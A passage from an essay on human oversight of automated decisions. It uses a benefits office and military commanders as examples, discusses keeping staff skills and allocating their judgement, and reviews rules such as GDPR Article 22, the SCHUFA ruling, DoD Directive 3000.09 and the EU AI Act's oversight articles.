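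A caseworker's skill may be even easier to lose, because nobody measures it. A clinic can count the growths its doctors find, but an office has no count of the hospital letters its staff overlooked. New caseworkers are in the worst position, because if a program sorts all the ordinary files from their first day, they will never learn what an ordinary file looks like and may have trouble recognising an exceptional one.

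Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. The office could give each caseworker a few complete files every week without the program's scores, and let her decide what to do before comparing her answer with the program's. This would keep her in practice and show the office where she and the program disagree. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, which an office that bought the program to save money is unlikely to welcome.

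### Judgement as a limited resource

If nobody can judge everything well, an office has to choose where to use its staff's judgement. Wood and Rebera develop this idea for military commanders. They think a commander should avoid opaque systems by default. She should hand a task to one only if she expects to otherwise exhaust her capacity for judgement before making all the important decisions, and has no safer way to reduce her workload.

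In Wood and Rebera's example, a commander facing an enemy advance can handle the present threats herself, but will be unable to keep up if the enemy opens a second front. She might then let an opaque system sort her sensor reports, or let it shoot down incoming missiles by itself while she makes all the other targeting decisions. Experience matters because a veteran can make a decision in a moment that would exhaust a beginner. Someone who can no longer judge well should withdraw, and Wood and Rebera remark that taking a nap is sometimes the right military decision.

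They imagine that each person has a "judgment meter" that runs from 100 to 0. Anyone who delegated tasks should be close to 0 by the end of the day, since otherwise she could have done more herself. They think this also helps prevent the loss of skills, because people who delegate only when they must will keep practising. They admit that it won't protect a narrow skill that people always delegate first, and they know of no sure way to protect one.

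The picture is helpful, but the rule has a serious problem. A commander who plans to finish the day at 0 will have no judgement left for an attack at dusk, and a caseworker who does the same will have almost none left for her last claimant. Wood and Rebera want people to keep a reserve for decisions they can foresee, but they think human judgement is most valuable when something unexpected happens. It would make more sense to plan to finish with some judgement left and accept that some delegation will turn out to have been unnecessary.

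They also give no way of reading the meter. The commander has to assess herself, and her ability to do so may be among the first things she loses when she is tired. Psychology offers only limited support for the idea of a single supply that people use up. A popular theory held that self-control works this way, but when Martin Hagger and colleagues ran a standard test of it in 23 laboratories in 2016, with more than 2,000 people, they found an effect close to zero. Self-control isn't the same as judgement, and tired people do make mistakes, but an office shouldn't plan its staffing as if judgement were a single supply that runs down.

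Caseworkers have more time for each file if they concentrate on fewer of them. Suppose the office has 1,000 files a month and 100 hours of caseworkers' time to check them. If they check every file, each gets 6 minutes, which isn't enough to call anyone. If the program proposes a reminder for 900 claimants and a review for the other 100, the office could spend 90 hours on the proposed reviews, or 54 minutes each. In that time a caseworker can read the letters, call the claimant and write down her reasons.

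That leaves 10 hours, which the office could use to look at 30 of the other 900 files for 20 minutes each. It should choose these at random, because the program may be wrong about which cases are simple, and some of the people who get a text message may badly need a call. Thirty files won't rescue most of these people, but they can reveal the problem. If a tenth of the 900 needed a call, the chance of a sample of 30 missing all of them would be

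$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. So the sensible part of the proposal survives without the meter. The office should concentrate its people where a mistake would do the most harm, and keep some of their time for checking whether the program has correctly identified those places.

Wood and Rebera's default against opaque systems is harder to defend in this office. A commander who makes a decision herself mainly uses up her own attention. But if the program is more accurate than the caseworkers at some task, refusing to use it until they are exhausted harms the claimants whose cases they get wrong in the meantime. The default is reasonable while nobody knows whether the program or the caseworkers are more accurate, and it becomes less reasonable as evidence comes in.

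### What the law requires

Laws on automated decisions mostly require a person to be present or able to intervene, on the assumption that this person can do the job. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty program seem acceptable because someone is supposedly watching it. He would require a public agency to show that using a program is appropriate at all and to give evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan.

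Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right against solely automated decisions, but it doesn't specify any ability that a human should bring to the decision. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person affected can at least obtain "human intervention", give her point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't specify what the human who intervenes should be able to see or understand. European regulators have partly filled this gap with guidelines that call for someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new wording would make the article less clearly a right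 to object, and it still wouldn't describe what the human is meant to contribute.

The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 made it harder to satisfy Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated result. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This fits Davidovic's argument, since both place the decision at the point where the outcome is settled rather than where someone signs. If the benefits official approves nearly every review that the program proposes, the office would have trouble arguing that he makes the decisions.

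The American rules on weapons do name an ability, which is judgement. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define judgement or specify how much is appropriate. American officials have explained that a person can exercise it through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't have to control the weapon by hand. The directive therefore allows an army to place human judgement well before the attack, which may be the best place for it or may be too early for anyone to notice that the target is a man holding up his trousers. Because the directive covers weapon systems, it may not apply to a program that only sorts intelligence for a commander, even if the program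 does most of the interpreting.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes into the most detail. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so it would probably cover a score that can lead to a sanction, though perhaps not one that only leads to a reminder.

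These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

Baum and Laux think Article 14 could protect people better than Article 22, because it concerns whether the overseer can be effective, not just whether a human took part. That seems right, but nearly all the abilities it lists are for understanding and controlling the machine. The official with the two buttons could have all of them, and know exactly how the program arrived at 85, without learning that the claimant has a child.
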